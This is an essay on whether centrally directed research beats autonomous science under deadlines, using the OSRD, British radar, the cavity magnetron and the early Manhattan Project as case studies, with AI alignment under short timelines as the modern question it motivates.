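# Do Deadlines Favour Directed Research? Wartime Science and AI Alignment

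## The argument from wartime science

In *autonomous allocation*, scientists choose their own problems and methods, guided by judgement, curiosity and the hope of credit from their peers. In *directed allocation*, a central body decides which problems people work on, and sometimes also who does the work and by what method. Academic science in peacetime is mostly autonomous, though its funders have some say. During the Second World War the American and British governments put thousands of academic scientists to work on military problems, and by 1945 the Allies had microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb.

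Ever since, people who want quick progress on a large problem have looked back to the war. They usually call for a new Manhattan Project, after the US Army programme that built the bomb. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, find such appeals in the Apollo programme, the War on Cancer, climate policy and the COVID-19 pandemic. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, looks to the same history for insights that may help people now developing AI. In The New Atlantis' *The Science Before the War*, M. Anthony Mills and Mark P. Mills dispute the usual lesson that a government seeking great technological feats must steer research towards practical goals as well as pay for it. The argument from wartime science has four premises.

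1. A central body directed wartime research.
2. That research succeeded, and fast.
3. It succeeded because a central body directed it.
4. The problem at hand today is like the wartime problems in the respects that made direction work.

If all four hold, a central body should direct research on today's problem too.

Few dispute that the research succeeded quickly. It is harder to tell whether direction was the cause, because it came with other things that speed up research. The American agency in charge had an effectively unrestricted budget. Gross and Sampat, using figures from the agency's official history, report that by October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the agency's projects had already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. The scientists also worked unusually hard. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one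 of the effort's leaders, reflected afterwards that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." There is no comparison case with the same war, money, talent and fear but no central body, so the American record cannot show by itself how much direction contributed. Mills and Mills offer a rival explanation, that the war programmes relied on discoveries curious scientists had made years earlier.

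Each new problem needs its own argument that it resembles the wartime ones. *AI alignment* is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. Some researchers hold *short timelines*, meaning they expect AI that can outperform people at most work, including research, within a few years. If they are right, alignment researchers are in a hurry, as radar researchers were. That could mean they face *urgency*, which is how fast a result loses value with delay, or a *deadline*, which is a date, known or uncertain, after which a result is worth little or nothing. A vaccine that arrives six months late has lost much of its value but still saves lives, while a weapon that arrives after the armistice has no effect on the war.

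Urgency is also only one way a problem might resemble radar or the bomb. The bomb had a *defined target*, a goal clear enough that people who disagreed about methods would agree on whether it had been reached. Physicists who disagreed about how to separate uranium would all have recognised a nuclear explosion. An equivalent target is much less obvious in a *pre-paradigmatic* field, a term that goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Gross and Sampat largely accept a similar argument by David Mowery and colleagues that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate research, because it had a specific technological goal and a single government customer, while climate research serves countless users with different needs.

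The word "direction" also covers three separate decisions: setting the goal, choosing the method, and stopping a project that is going nowhere. A central body can make one of these decisions and leave the others alone. A government might name a disease and let laboratories choose how to attack it. A foundation might let scientists choose their own problems but stop funding them after three years without results. The power to stop projects is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal when time is short. A scientist who has spent years on a method has reasons to continue with it, and meanwhile the people and materials committed to it cannot be used elsewhere.

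### Science without a director

The case for autonomy starts from *private information*, which is what a researcher knows about a problem or method that a central planner does not. Much of this knowledge is hard to convey to a planner, such as a hunch about a technique or a sense of which published result is shaky. A researcher who chooses her own problem can act on it directly.

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher used a model to show that competition for credit can spread scientists over rival methods without a planner, even when one method looks best. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten chemists all work on a method with a 60 per cent chance of success, so each has about a 6 per cent chance of getting the credit. A rival method would give a lone chemist a 10 per cent chance, so an ambitious one switches. If her departure lowers the first method's chance by only two points, and the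 two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises from 60 to about 62 per cent. Competition need not spread scientists in the best proportions, however, so a planner who knows the odds has some room to improve on the result.

The chemist Michael Polanyi went further and argued that nobody could plan science at all. He had visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and disliked what he saw of state-directed research there. In 1939 the British scientist J. D. Bernal, a member of the Communist Party, published *The Social Function of Science*. According to *A Road Not Taken* (Backhouse and Maas, 2017), Bernal asked in the book why the public should pay for the private activities of scientists beyond political control. Polanyi became Bernal's chief opponent and was active in the Society for Freedom in Science. *Michael Polanyi and Early Neoliberalism* (Beddeleem, 2019)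 recounts how the society rallied scientists behind the idea that free science and liberal institutions could not survive without each other.

"You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," Polanyi wrote, in a passage quoted in Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*. He argued that important advances are unpredictable, even to scientists, so no committee, however distinguished, could assign the right problems. He also did not accept that haste by itself favours planning. He compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish as quickly as possible. If each helper takes away an equal share of the pieces, they get nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They have to work on one puzzle, each responding to what the others have just put in place, so that the fit of the pieces coordinates them without a supervisor.

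Fehér points out two weaknesses. The puzzle shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, whereas Polanyi wanted to show that it does harm. The comparison also depends on science being one logically coherent body whose parts fit together like puzzle pieces, and Polanyi took this for granted. More important for the argument from wartime, Polanyi applied his argument only to pure science, the search for truth for its own sake. In applied science, where the task comes from outside, he thought direction did no harm and might even be needed. Radar sets and bombs are therefore not evidence against him, and the question becomes whether a new problem is more like building radar or more like discovering the physics behind it.

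The puzzle analogy is also harder to apply in a war, because helpers can respond to one another's moves only if they can see them, and military secrecy prevents that. The American war agency let its weapons divisions tell one another only what the work required. Under such secrecy, someone at the centre has to do part of the coordinating.

### How the OSRD worked

That agency was the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran American civilian war research from 1941. It grew out of the smaller National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt approved in June 1940 at the urging of Vannevar Bush, an engineer and the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Bush led both. The committee started with eight members and no precedent, and it decided at once to contract research out to universities and firms instead of doing the work itself, a radical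 step for the time. Spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. Gross and Sampat calculate that by the end the OSRD had spent over $536 million on research and development across more than 2,500 contracts, though a later summary of theirs gives over 2,200 contracts for 1940 to 1945. Ten states received about 90 per cent of the money.

Goal-setting was less top-down than the word "directed" suggests. On the weapons side, ideas could come from the OSRD's own specialist sections, the armed services or an Allied government. A section turned each idea into a short proposal with a plan, likely contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings and Bush made the final decision, though he could also approve urgent requests on the spot. The medical side worked more like a modern grant agency. Laboratories sent in proposals, committees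 of medical researchers gave each one a letter grade, and the OSRD usually followed the grades. On both sides, a project had to help win a war, preferably the current one. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready in time.

In his 1970 memoirs, Bush wrote that "most of the worthwhile programs" had "originated at grass roots", in the sections where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. If he was right, the centre mostly chose among goals that other people had proposed, and so used their private information. His account calls for some caution, because he spent the postwar years arguing against government control of science and it supported his case. Gross and Sampat also warn that, in general, the people who ran the OSRD had policy agendas when they wrote its history. Still, the weekly procedure is consistent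 with Bush's account.

The contracts are firmer evidence about who chose the method. A contractor agreed to study a given problem and submit a final report by a set date. The contract stated the objective in general terms, and according to Irvin Stewart, the OSRD's executive secretary, "no attempt was made to dictate the method of handling the problem." Bush called this "giving a man his head" and saw no conflict between it and agreeing on objectives with him beforehand.

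The contractors' freedom did not extend to everyone in their laboratories. After the war, the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that administrators had cut urgent research into small pieces and employed young scientists for very specific purposes, as Time reported in *The Danger of Importance*. The OSRD's leaders had different ideas about how a laboratory should run. Backhouse and Maas describe Conant's ideal as the individual genius with room for dissent and debate. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, thought that creative people could do very well in long collaborative experiments under an intelligent planner. MIT housed the main radar laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people.

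The centre kept firmer control over stopping projects. Contracts were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if progress warranted it, so a weak project could lapse. In medical research, committees followed progress and identified which projects to prioritise and which to end.

This control over when projects ended made it easier to start many of them. Where nobody knew which method would work, the OSRD often paid for *parallel approaches*, in which several rival methods were tried at once. *Duplication*, by contrast, is effort wasted when several groups do the same thing unknowingly or in a race. Part of the job of the OSRD's advisory council, which included army and navy representatives, was to avoid it. In peacetime the two can be hard to tell apart. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) argues that overlapping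 projects that might look inefficient in ordinary times can make sense in a crisis, because they bring the answer sooner and because spending too much then does far less harm than spending too little.

The OSRD's record partly supports the first premise. The centre approved the goals and could end projects, but it mostly left methods to the researchers. These contracts give little support to anyone who wants to copy the wartime approach by telling researchers how to do their research.

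### Kilgore against Bush

Americans were arguing about what to keep from this system well before the war ended. From 1942, Harley Kilgore, a New Deal senator from West Virginia, introduced a series of bills aimed at creating a national science foundation. He wanted the government to keep steering research in peacetime, for purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside, as The Wilson Quarterly recounts. He also wanted to spread the money across the country and make the results public property instead of private patents. Big business was his main target. By the end of the war 68 companies were receiving 66 per cent of federal research investment, and Kilgore complained that science was becoming a "handmaiden" of corporate research.

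Others drew a broader lesson in favour of planning. The New Atlantis reprints a line in which the science editor of the *New York Times* argued that government should give up laissez-faire in science, as it already had in economic policy.

Bush, Conant and Compton all opposed Kilgore's plan as bureaucratic interference. Bush shared Kilgore's worry about industry's grip on science, but he didn't think government control would solve the problem. He told the presidential adviser Bernard Baruch that the issue was whether the country would support science or "whether it is also going to be controlled". In November 1944 Roosevelt formally asked Bush what government should do for science after the war, a request Bush had helped to bring about in order to head off Kilgore. Bush answered in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush 1945), which came out in July 1945, a few days before Kilgore released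 a plan of his own.

Bush warned that peacetime was very different and that the country should be careful about bringing wartime methods into it. He wanted to "remove the rigid controls which we have had to impose". He explained that war research had mostly applied existing knowledge, while peacetime science had to produce new knowledge. He proposed a foundation that would fund basic research in universities and institutes and leave them "internal control of policy, personnel, and the method and scope of research". In terms of the three decisions, Kilgore wanted government to keep control of the goal, while Bush wanted it to give up control of nearly everything except the funding.

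Bush, who knew the OSRD as well as anyone, did not reject the whole argument from wartime science. His report warned against using wartime methods in peacetime, but shortly after the war he also called the OSRD's methods a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", without saying which undertakings he meant. Gross and Sampat note that the report drew no specific lessons for future crises. Neither the report nor the remark directly addresses a problem that arises in peacetime and comes with a deadline.

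President Truman vetoed one bill because it did not let him appoint the new agency's director, and in 1950 he signed a compromise that created the National Science Foundation. The foundation would emphasize basic research, as Bush wanted, but the president would appoint its director, as Kilgore had demanded, and it could set an overall research agenda. It was also small. While Congress argued, the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health had inherited the OSRD's medical projects, and the armed services had kept weapons research. Agencies like these, with specific missions, went on to provide most of the federal money for research.

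## Radar in Britain and the United States

Radar was the OSRD's largest weapons programme. It grew out of British work that began in 1935 with a question about whether a death ray was feasible.

### From the death ray to Chain Home

At that time Britain could detect approaching bombers only by eye and ear. Engineers had planned a line of giant sound reflectors to guard the south-eastern approaches to London. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the largest could pick up an aircraft 30 to 40 kilometres away, giving about four minutes' warning, but the aircraft would have flown about another 15 kilometres by the time the sound arrived. H. E. Wimperis, the director of research at the Air Ministry, set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to consider how recent science could strengthen air defence.

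Before the committee met, Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough, the much narrower question of whether a beam of radiation could disable an aircraft or its pilot. Inventors proposed death rays so regularly that the ministry had offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, but nobody had won the money.

Watson-Watt passed the problem to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. The calculation treated the pilot as 75 kilograms of water, with a cross-section of one square metre, 600 metres from the transmitter. To warm by 2°C in ten minutes, he would have to absorb about a kilowatt. But a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over some 4.5 million square metres at that distance. *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999) puts the total power needed at about 5 gigawatts. A good aerial could concentrate the beam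 roughly 160-fold, reducing this to 30 megawatts, still far beyond any transmitter of the day. In any case, a metal aircraft would have shielded the crew.

Post Office engineers had noticed that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception, and according to Purbeck Radar, Wilkins then proposed using reflected radio waves to detect aircraft instead, which the ministry had not asked for. Watson-Watt ended his memorandum on the death ray by offering figures on this "less unpromising" problem. Tizard's committee heard about it at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, and asked for the figures.

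For the second calculation, Wilkins and Watson-Watt treated the bomber as an aerial. A metal wing 25 metres across resonates with radio waves 50 metres long, absorbing them and re-emitting some of the energy. They assumed a bomber 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away. Austin's reconstruction gives an echo at the ground of about 15 millionths of a volt per metre for every ampere in the transmitting aerial. Broadcasting transmitters ran at about 15 amperes, so even after a generous allowance for losses the echo would be about a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which ordinary receivers could detect. Watson-Watt still worried that they had got a factor of ten wrong, but added that "even that would not be fatal".

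The proposed system needed little new science. *The invention of Radar*, by the UK Solar System Data Centre (UKSSDC), explains that the system combined two existing lines of research. Radio researchers were already timing echoes to measure the height of reflecting layers in the upper atmosphere and using direction finders to locate thunderstorms.

The ministry wanted a demonstration before it went further. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding offered £10,000 if the test worked, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry. In a van nearby, Wilkins had arranged two aerials so that the signals arriving directly from the transmitter cancelled out, and only a reflection from the aircraft could move the trace on the screen. The equipment detected the bomber at an estimated range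 of eight miles.

Work on a ground station began on the Suffolk coast in May, and by July the team was following aircraft more than 30 miles out. By Good Friday 1939, five months before the war, a chain of 20 stations called Chain Home was operating along the south and east coasts.

The government needed a way to stop bombers, and two radio researchers changed the research target from a death ray to radar. The broad brief of Tizard's committee helped. If Wimperis had simply commissioned a death ray, he might have received only a report that death rays were impossible.

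After ten years at the centre of a directed programme, Watson-Watt argued for autonomous allocation in *British Radar in WW2* (1945). By his account, both the military need and the elements of the solution were old by 1935. The elements existed because radio researchers had spent years studying how waves travel, without trying to build better sets. He concluded that a country gains more from having many scientists "free to nose around" than from large establishments working on requirements already written down.

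But his own account complicates that lesson. He wrote that quite a number of people had thought of detecting aircraft by radio, but all had apparently dismissed it as impractical. Only the threat of bombing made anyone work out the details, and made officials accept a system so inefficient that they would have rejected it in almost any other circumstances. Free research had produced the parts, but they went unused until somebody with an urgent problem asked about them.

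### The cavity magnetron

Chain Home used waves of 15 to 30 metres, which required aerials on masts as high as 350 feet. Shorter waves would allow sets small enough to fit in ships and aircraft, as IMechE's *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron* explains. They would also make a narrow beam possible. Early airborne sets sent waves in all directions, and the echo from the ground drowned out any target farther away than the ground, so a fighter at 3,000 metres could not detect a bomber 4,000 metres ahead. According to Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, engineers judged the best wavelength to be about 10 centimetres and wanted at least a kilowatt of power. The sources then available produced a few watts.

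The Admiralty gave this problem to Mark Oliphant's physics department at the University of Birmingham. Oliphant put most of his group on the klystron, a recent American device in which a narrow beam of electrons excites radio waves inside metal cavities. By the time John Randall and Harry Boot returned from a spell at a radar station, he had already handed out the interesting jobs, so they were left to test whether an older kind of valve, the Barkhausen–Kurz tube, would work as a receiver. It did not, and they later described themselves as "unsuccessful and disenchanted", in a recollection quoted by Mike Diprose in the Defence Electronics History Society's *Transmission Lines* (2017).

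In November 1939, "at the risk of incurring some unpopularity from our fellow workers", Randall and Boot turned to the problem everyone else was working on. They thought the klystron could not produce enough power because only so much current fits into a narrow beam. The magnetron, a valve in which a magnetic field bends the electrons' paths around a central cathode, needs no such beam, but existing magnetrons made poor use of resonating cavities. Randall and Boot combined the magnetron with the klystron's resonating cavities. They bored six cylindrical holes around the cathode in a solid copper block, which would carry away the heat, and cut a slot from each hole into the central space. They chose the size of the holes using a formula from a 1902 book on electric waves, which gave the resonant wavelength of a wire loop as 7.94 times its diameter. Holes 12 millimetres across should therefore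 give a wavelength of about 9.5 centimetres.

John Randall and Harry Boot first switched on their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940, and it burned out a series of car headlamp bulbs connected to its output. It produced about 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres, roughly a hundred times the power previously available at that wavelength.

Randall and Boot pursued the goal the Admiralty had set, but they chose their own method and abandoned the job Oliphant had given them. Their move resembles that of Kitcher's chemist, who leaves the crowded method for the neglected one, although they seem to have acted out of boredom as much as ambition. Diprose thinks their isolation helped by giving them time to think without interference. He also believes they had a good deal of advice from Eric Megaw, a magnetron expert at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, which would make them less alone than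 the usual story suggests. Burman, in *Summary of Magnetron Development*, finds it surprising that Oliphant's group put no initial effort into magnetrons when so much about them was already public.

The Birmingham group was not the first to build a cavity magnetron. Soviet engineers had a four-cavity one giving about 300 watts at 9 centimetres in 1937, and a Japanese company working for the navy had an eight-cavity one giving about 500 watts at 10 centimetres in 1939. Neither affected the course of the war. The Japanese navy started work on radar that used short, powerful pulses only after a delegation to Germany learned in 1941 that the British were using them. Unlike the others, the Birmingham group had a customer that already ran a pulsed radar system and knew exactly what a strong 10-centimetre source was for. The Birmingham prototype could not be used in the field because it had wax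 seals, a permanent vacuum pump and a heavy electromagnet. In April 1940 the Admiralty gave GEC a contract to turn it into a working valve. Megaw's team had a version running by the end of June, and by mid-August a prototype radar that used a magnetron was detecting aircraft.

The magnetron therefore gives some support to both sides. Direction accounts for the choice of wavelength, the money and the quick route to production, but not for the idea. If Oliphant had insisted that his staff stick to their tasks, he would probably have got a better klystron instead of the magnetron.

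### The Radiation Laboratory

In the autumn of 1940 Tizard led a mission that took one of GEC's magnetrons to the United States. American scientists had already formed a committee on microwaves, but they had no strong microwave source. When Bell Labs tested the magnetron, it gave ten times the power of the best American triodes at five times the frequency, according to Burman.

Research at MIT's new Radiation Laboratory, whose name was deliberately misleading, began on 10 November 1940, months before the contract was final. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists, who by January 1941 were testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The staff eventually numbered nearly 4,000, most of them in one building. Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, counts more than 100 radar systems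 that used the laboratory's magnetrons.

The laboratory improved one technology step by step, which Gross and Sampat contrast with the atomic bomb and malaria programmes, where rival methods ran side by side. A sequential approach doesn't protect against choosing the wrong method, but designers learn something from each version that helps with the next. Gross and Sampat suggest that radar could be developed this way because its science was more advanced and, once Britain had supplied the magnetron, the remaining work was mostly applying and refining a technique. That seems right, and it also shows how much the Americans owed to others who had already resolved the uncertainty. A year earlier, when nobody knew which valve would produce the power, Birmingham had needed two approaches, and it had the second only because Randall and Boot were fed up.

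As the laboratory grew, someone suggested that it was becoming too large to run efficiently and that other universities should take over parts of the microwave work. The National Defense Research Committee refused because it thought a split would make the laboratory less efficient and cause trouble with security and coordination. A change in one part of a radar set often forces changes in others. Henry Guerlac, the historian of the American radar programme, noted that the argument did not necessarily hold for some kinds of fundamental research, which could be spread out more easily.

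The committee did move work with different objectives out of the laboratory. The group that studied how to jam enemy radar went to Harvard and became a separate laboratory with about 800 staff. But manufacturers needed closer contact with the original laboratory than anyone had planned. The scientists had expected firms to copy rough working models. That failed, so firms sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device, and by the last years of the war these engineers often stayed with a project from beginning to end.

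### The Sunday Soviets

The main British radar establishment, later called the Telecommunications Research Establishment, connected researchers with users less formally. A. P. Rowe, formerly secretary of Tizard's committee, took over its management in 1938. In 1940 he began inviting senior officers to spend Sundays with the scientists and engineers, at first in a hotel in Swanage. People called these meetings "Sunday Soviets". According to Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'*, even the most junior staff could put forward ideas, and a good idea could go ahead at once because the people who could approve it were in the room.

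The Sunday Soviets let people pool their private information, such as an officer's knowledge of what went wrong on a night patrol and a physicist's knowledge of what a circuit could do. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a review of Louis Brown's history of wartime radar, treats this close contact between scientists and officers as a distinctive British strength. In Polanyi's analogy, puzzle-solvers need to see one another's moves, and the meetings made this possible inside a secret programme.

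J. R. Whitehead's *Memoirs of a Boffin* describes the rapid production of a radio beacon for pilots in Fighter and Coastal Commands, who urgently needed help finding their way back to base. Whitehead's colleague F. C. Williams had the idea of a beacon that the radar already in their aircraft could recognise, and the establishment asked Whitehead for about 125 as fast as possible. He decided that the only quick way was to take parts from another production line. He built a prototype in 48 hours, helped teach newly recruited women to assemble the rest, and had the whole batch 30 days after he arrived at the factory.

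### Who decided what

In both countries central authorities identified the military need, but researchers had a large say in turning it into a target. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes the OSRD's priorities as driven by military demand. This fits the Radiation Laboratory, where the Army wanted radar sets for its planes, better than Britain in 1935, when the ministry first asked for something that could not work. Even after Chain Home, officers and scientists worked out many of the targets together.

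The researchers chose their methods almost entirely themselves. Wilkins chose the wavelength for his calculation, and Randall and Boot chose their valve despite their assignment. The National Defense Research Committee insisted on a single laboratory but left the design of the sets to the people working there.

The centre made its firmest decisions about which work to stop and which to continue. It ended work on the sound reflectors in 1935, four years before Chain Home was complete, because radar looked so promising. Dowding's £10,000 in funding depended on the Daventry test. The centre also let some work that strayed from the plan continue, through good sense or perhaps luck.

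### A goal that was easy to check

These decisions were easier to make well because people could tell quickly whether a device worked. The physics of sending, reflecting and receiving radio waves was well known before the war, so a few pages of arithmetic could rule out the death ray and give a rough figure for the echo from a bomber. An official who knew no physics could then watch a test. On 24 July 1935 the team tracked a Wallace aircraft out to 34 miles and saw an unexpected second echo, which they took to be a formation of three aircraft, one of which seemed to break away. When the Wallace landed, its pilot reported seeing three Hawker Harts, one of which had left the other two.

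Tests like this continued throughout the war. The British establishment had its own flight of aircraft, and Whitehead once asked a pilot to fly 50 miles out over the Channel at a height of 50 feet to test how well the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked at very low altitude. MIT's site was convenient partly because Boston's airport was close by. Radar detection was a fully defined target, so two engineers who disagreed about a design could build both versions, fly them and compare the ranges.

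Air defence was harder to check. A radar station that detects a bomber is useful only if its report reaches a fighter in time, which takes telephone lines, plotting rooms, trained operators and commanders who trust the information. The British had built a system like this for daytime defence but were slow to see that they needed radar coverage inland to guide fighters at night. They introduced it late in 1940, and it became effective early in 1941, after months of night raids on their cities. American forces at Pearl Harbor had adequate radar in December 1941 but no effective plan for using it.

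## The atomic bomb

Engineers could test a radar set by flying an aircraft past it, but nobody could test an atomic bomb on a small scale, because below a certain quantity of material there is no explosion. For more than two years after the discovery that uranium atoms could be split, physicists could not say with confidence whether a bomb was possible, and the US government gave the question little money. People who call for a new Manhattan Project, for AI alignment or anything else, usually have in mind the years from 1942, when the government had decided that a bomb was possible and was paying for several ways of making one.

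### From an open question to a target

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei break roughly in half when neutrons strike them. Each break, or fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

In the United States, the pressure for a programme came mostly from physicists who had fled fascism in Europe, above all the Hungarian Leo Szilard. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, scientists first approached the Army and Navy, which provided no money. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, who set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Four months later the government made its first outlay, $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history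 (Gosling, 2010).

The committee was slow, but it had little evidence to work with. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, or isotope, that splits far more readily. Most physicists who considered a bomb imagined one containing tons of natural uranium. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

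Early in 1940 Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. Both were refugees at the University of Birmingham, where Randall and Boot were building their magnetron at the same time. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. At the critical size, fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* assumed that almost every collision would cause a fission and that each fission would release 2.3 neutrons. It estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and that the critical radius would be 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of uranium that size weighs about 600 grams.

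They also worked out how fast the reaction would go. A bomb that depended on slow neutrons, as most earlier proposals did, would blow itself apart after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosives. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would multiply within a few billionths of a second, so much of the energy would come out before the metal could expand.

The 600 grams was a large underestimate. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had used a figure for how easily a neutron hits a nucleus that was about three times too high, as a note added to the memorandum in 1994 explains. The critical radius grows in proportion to the distance a neutron travels, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so this error alone made the mass about 30 times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*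 (2024) nevertheless describes the analysis as "fundamentally sound". An aircraft could still carry 46 kilograms, so the conclusion still held, but the error made the job look much easier than it was. Frisch and Peierls had named the critical size as their one uncertainty and urged the government to separate a little uranium-235 at once to settle it.

The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to check the idea. The committee began with "more skepticism than belief" but concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. It also warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

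American reviewers had not got as far. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton told Vannevar Bush that a bomb could not come before 1945, and it discussed only bombs that used slow neutrons. A second review in July predicted no immediate uses. Days later Bush and Conant saw a draft of the MAUD report, and Bush asked Compton's committee to look again. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on the prospects of a fission bomb made with uranium-235. According to Gosling, Compton's group estimated that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms and that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942.

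Briggs's committee probably delayed the Americans by some months. Paying for a few cheap experiments was a reasonable response to the evidence of 1939, but the committee went on treating uranium mainly as a source of power after Frisch and Peierls, in Birmingham, had shown that the important question was about fast neutrons in uranium-235. The two physicists chose that question themselves, and officials had no target to organise a programme around until they had answered it.

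### Five horses

The bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had identified in early 1941. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238 and only about 1 per cent lighter, so engineers had to separate the two by weight. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, then called a "pile". Because plutonium is a different element, chemists could extract it from the uranium chemically.

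By May 1942 there were five serious routes. Gross and Sampat quote James Phinney Baxter, the OSRD's official historian, who described them as "five horses running neck and neck". A sixth, thermal diffusion, had already dropped out.

| Route | How it was meant to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spin uranium gas so that the lighter isotope collects near the centre | Cancelled in November 1942 after repeated breakdowns |
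| Gaseous diffusion | Pump uranium gas through many porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass more easily | Full-scale plant; its product fed the electromagnetic plant |
| Electromagnetic | Send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter ones more | Full-scale plant; final stage of enrichment |
| Graphite pile | Make plutonium in a reactor that uses graphite to slow the neutrons | Full-scale reactors at Hanford, Washington |
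| Heavy-water pile | The same, with heavy water in place of graphite | Dropped in 1943 |
| Thermal diffusion | Heat one wall of a pipe and cool the other, so that the lighter isotope collects near the hot wall | Rejected in 1940, revived in 1944 |

After Pearl Harbor, Bush gave the diffusion and centrifuge work to Harold Urey at Columbia, the electromagnetic work to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and the piles to Compton at Chicago. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Briggs and Conant recommended scientific contracts to Bush after conferring with these programme chiefs, while a separate planning board recommended engineering contracts. In March, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that he expected to choose the most promising methods by the summer and then hand the whole matter to the War Department. Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence".

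Bush could not choose by the summer. On 14 May Conant told him that all five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseeable delays might make some six months or a year slower than others. Dropping two or three of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously", he wrote in a letter quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). Each route was likely to cost about $100 million. Briggs and the three programme chiefs proposed starting pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved any of them. According to the Nuclear Museum, participants at a meeting on 23 May informally predicted six bombs by July 1944. The first was not ready until July 1945.

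In September the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. A few weeks later he asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb, expecting them to say within 25 or 50 per cent. They said "within a factor of ten". Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

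Groves could not wait for a better figure. In November he and the project's policy committee cancelled the centrifuge and decided to take the other main routes straight to full-scale plants. On 1 December he told the chemical firm DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi's pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. It ran at half a watt, and Gross and Sampat report that at that power it would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

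Groves made firm decisions about time and money but often left the choice of design to others. In October 1942 he gave Compton's Chicago laboratory a week to settle on a pile design, telling the scientists that even a wrong decision was better than none, but he did not say which design he wanted. DuPont preferred to cool the pile with helium but later adopted the scientists' water-cooled design. The scientists still lost much of their independence. Once DuPont took over construction, the Chicago physicists worked mostly as its consultants, and they resented it.

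The OSRD transferred its fission contracts to the Army on 1 May 1943. It had spent about $19 million, under 1 per cent of the $2.2 billion that the Manhattan Project eventually cost. Gross and Sampat write that the transfer came only when the basic science was established. This is true of the chain reaction, but chemists had isolated their first weighable amount of plutonium less than a year earlier, and its behaviour in bulk was still largely unknown.

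Skipping the pilot stage caused trouble. When the first electromagnetic units started up in late 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out. Groves had to shut the first set down and send the coils back to the manufacturer. The gaseous diffusion plant was under construction before anyone had made an adequate barrier for it.

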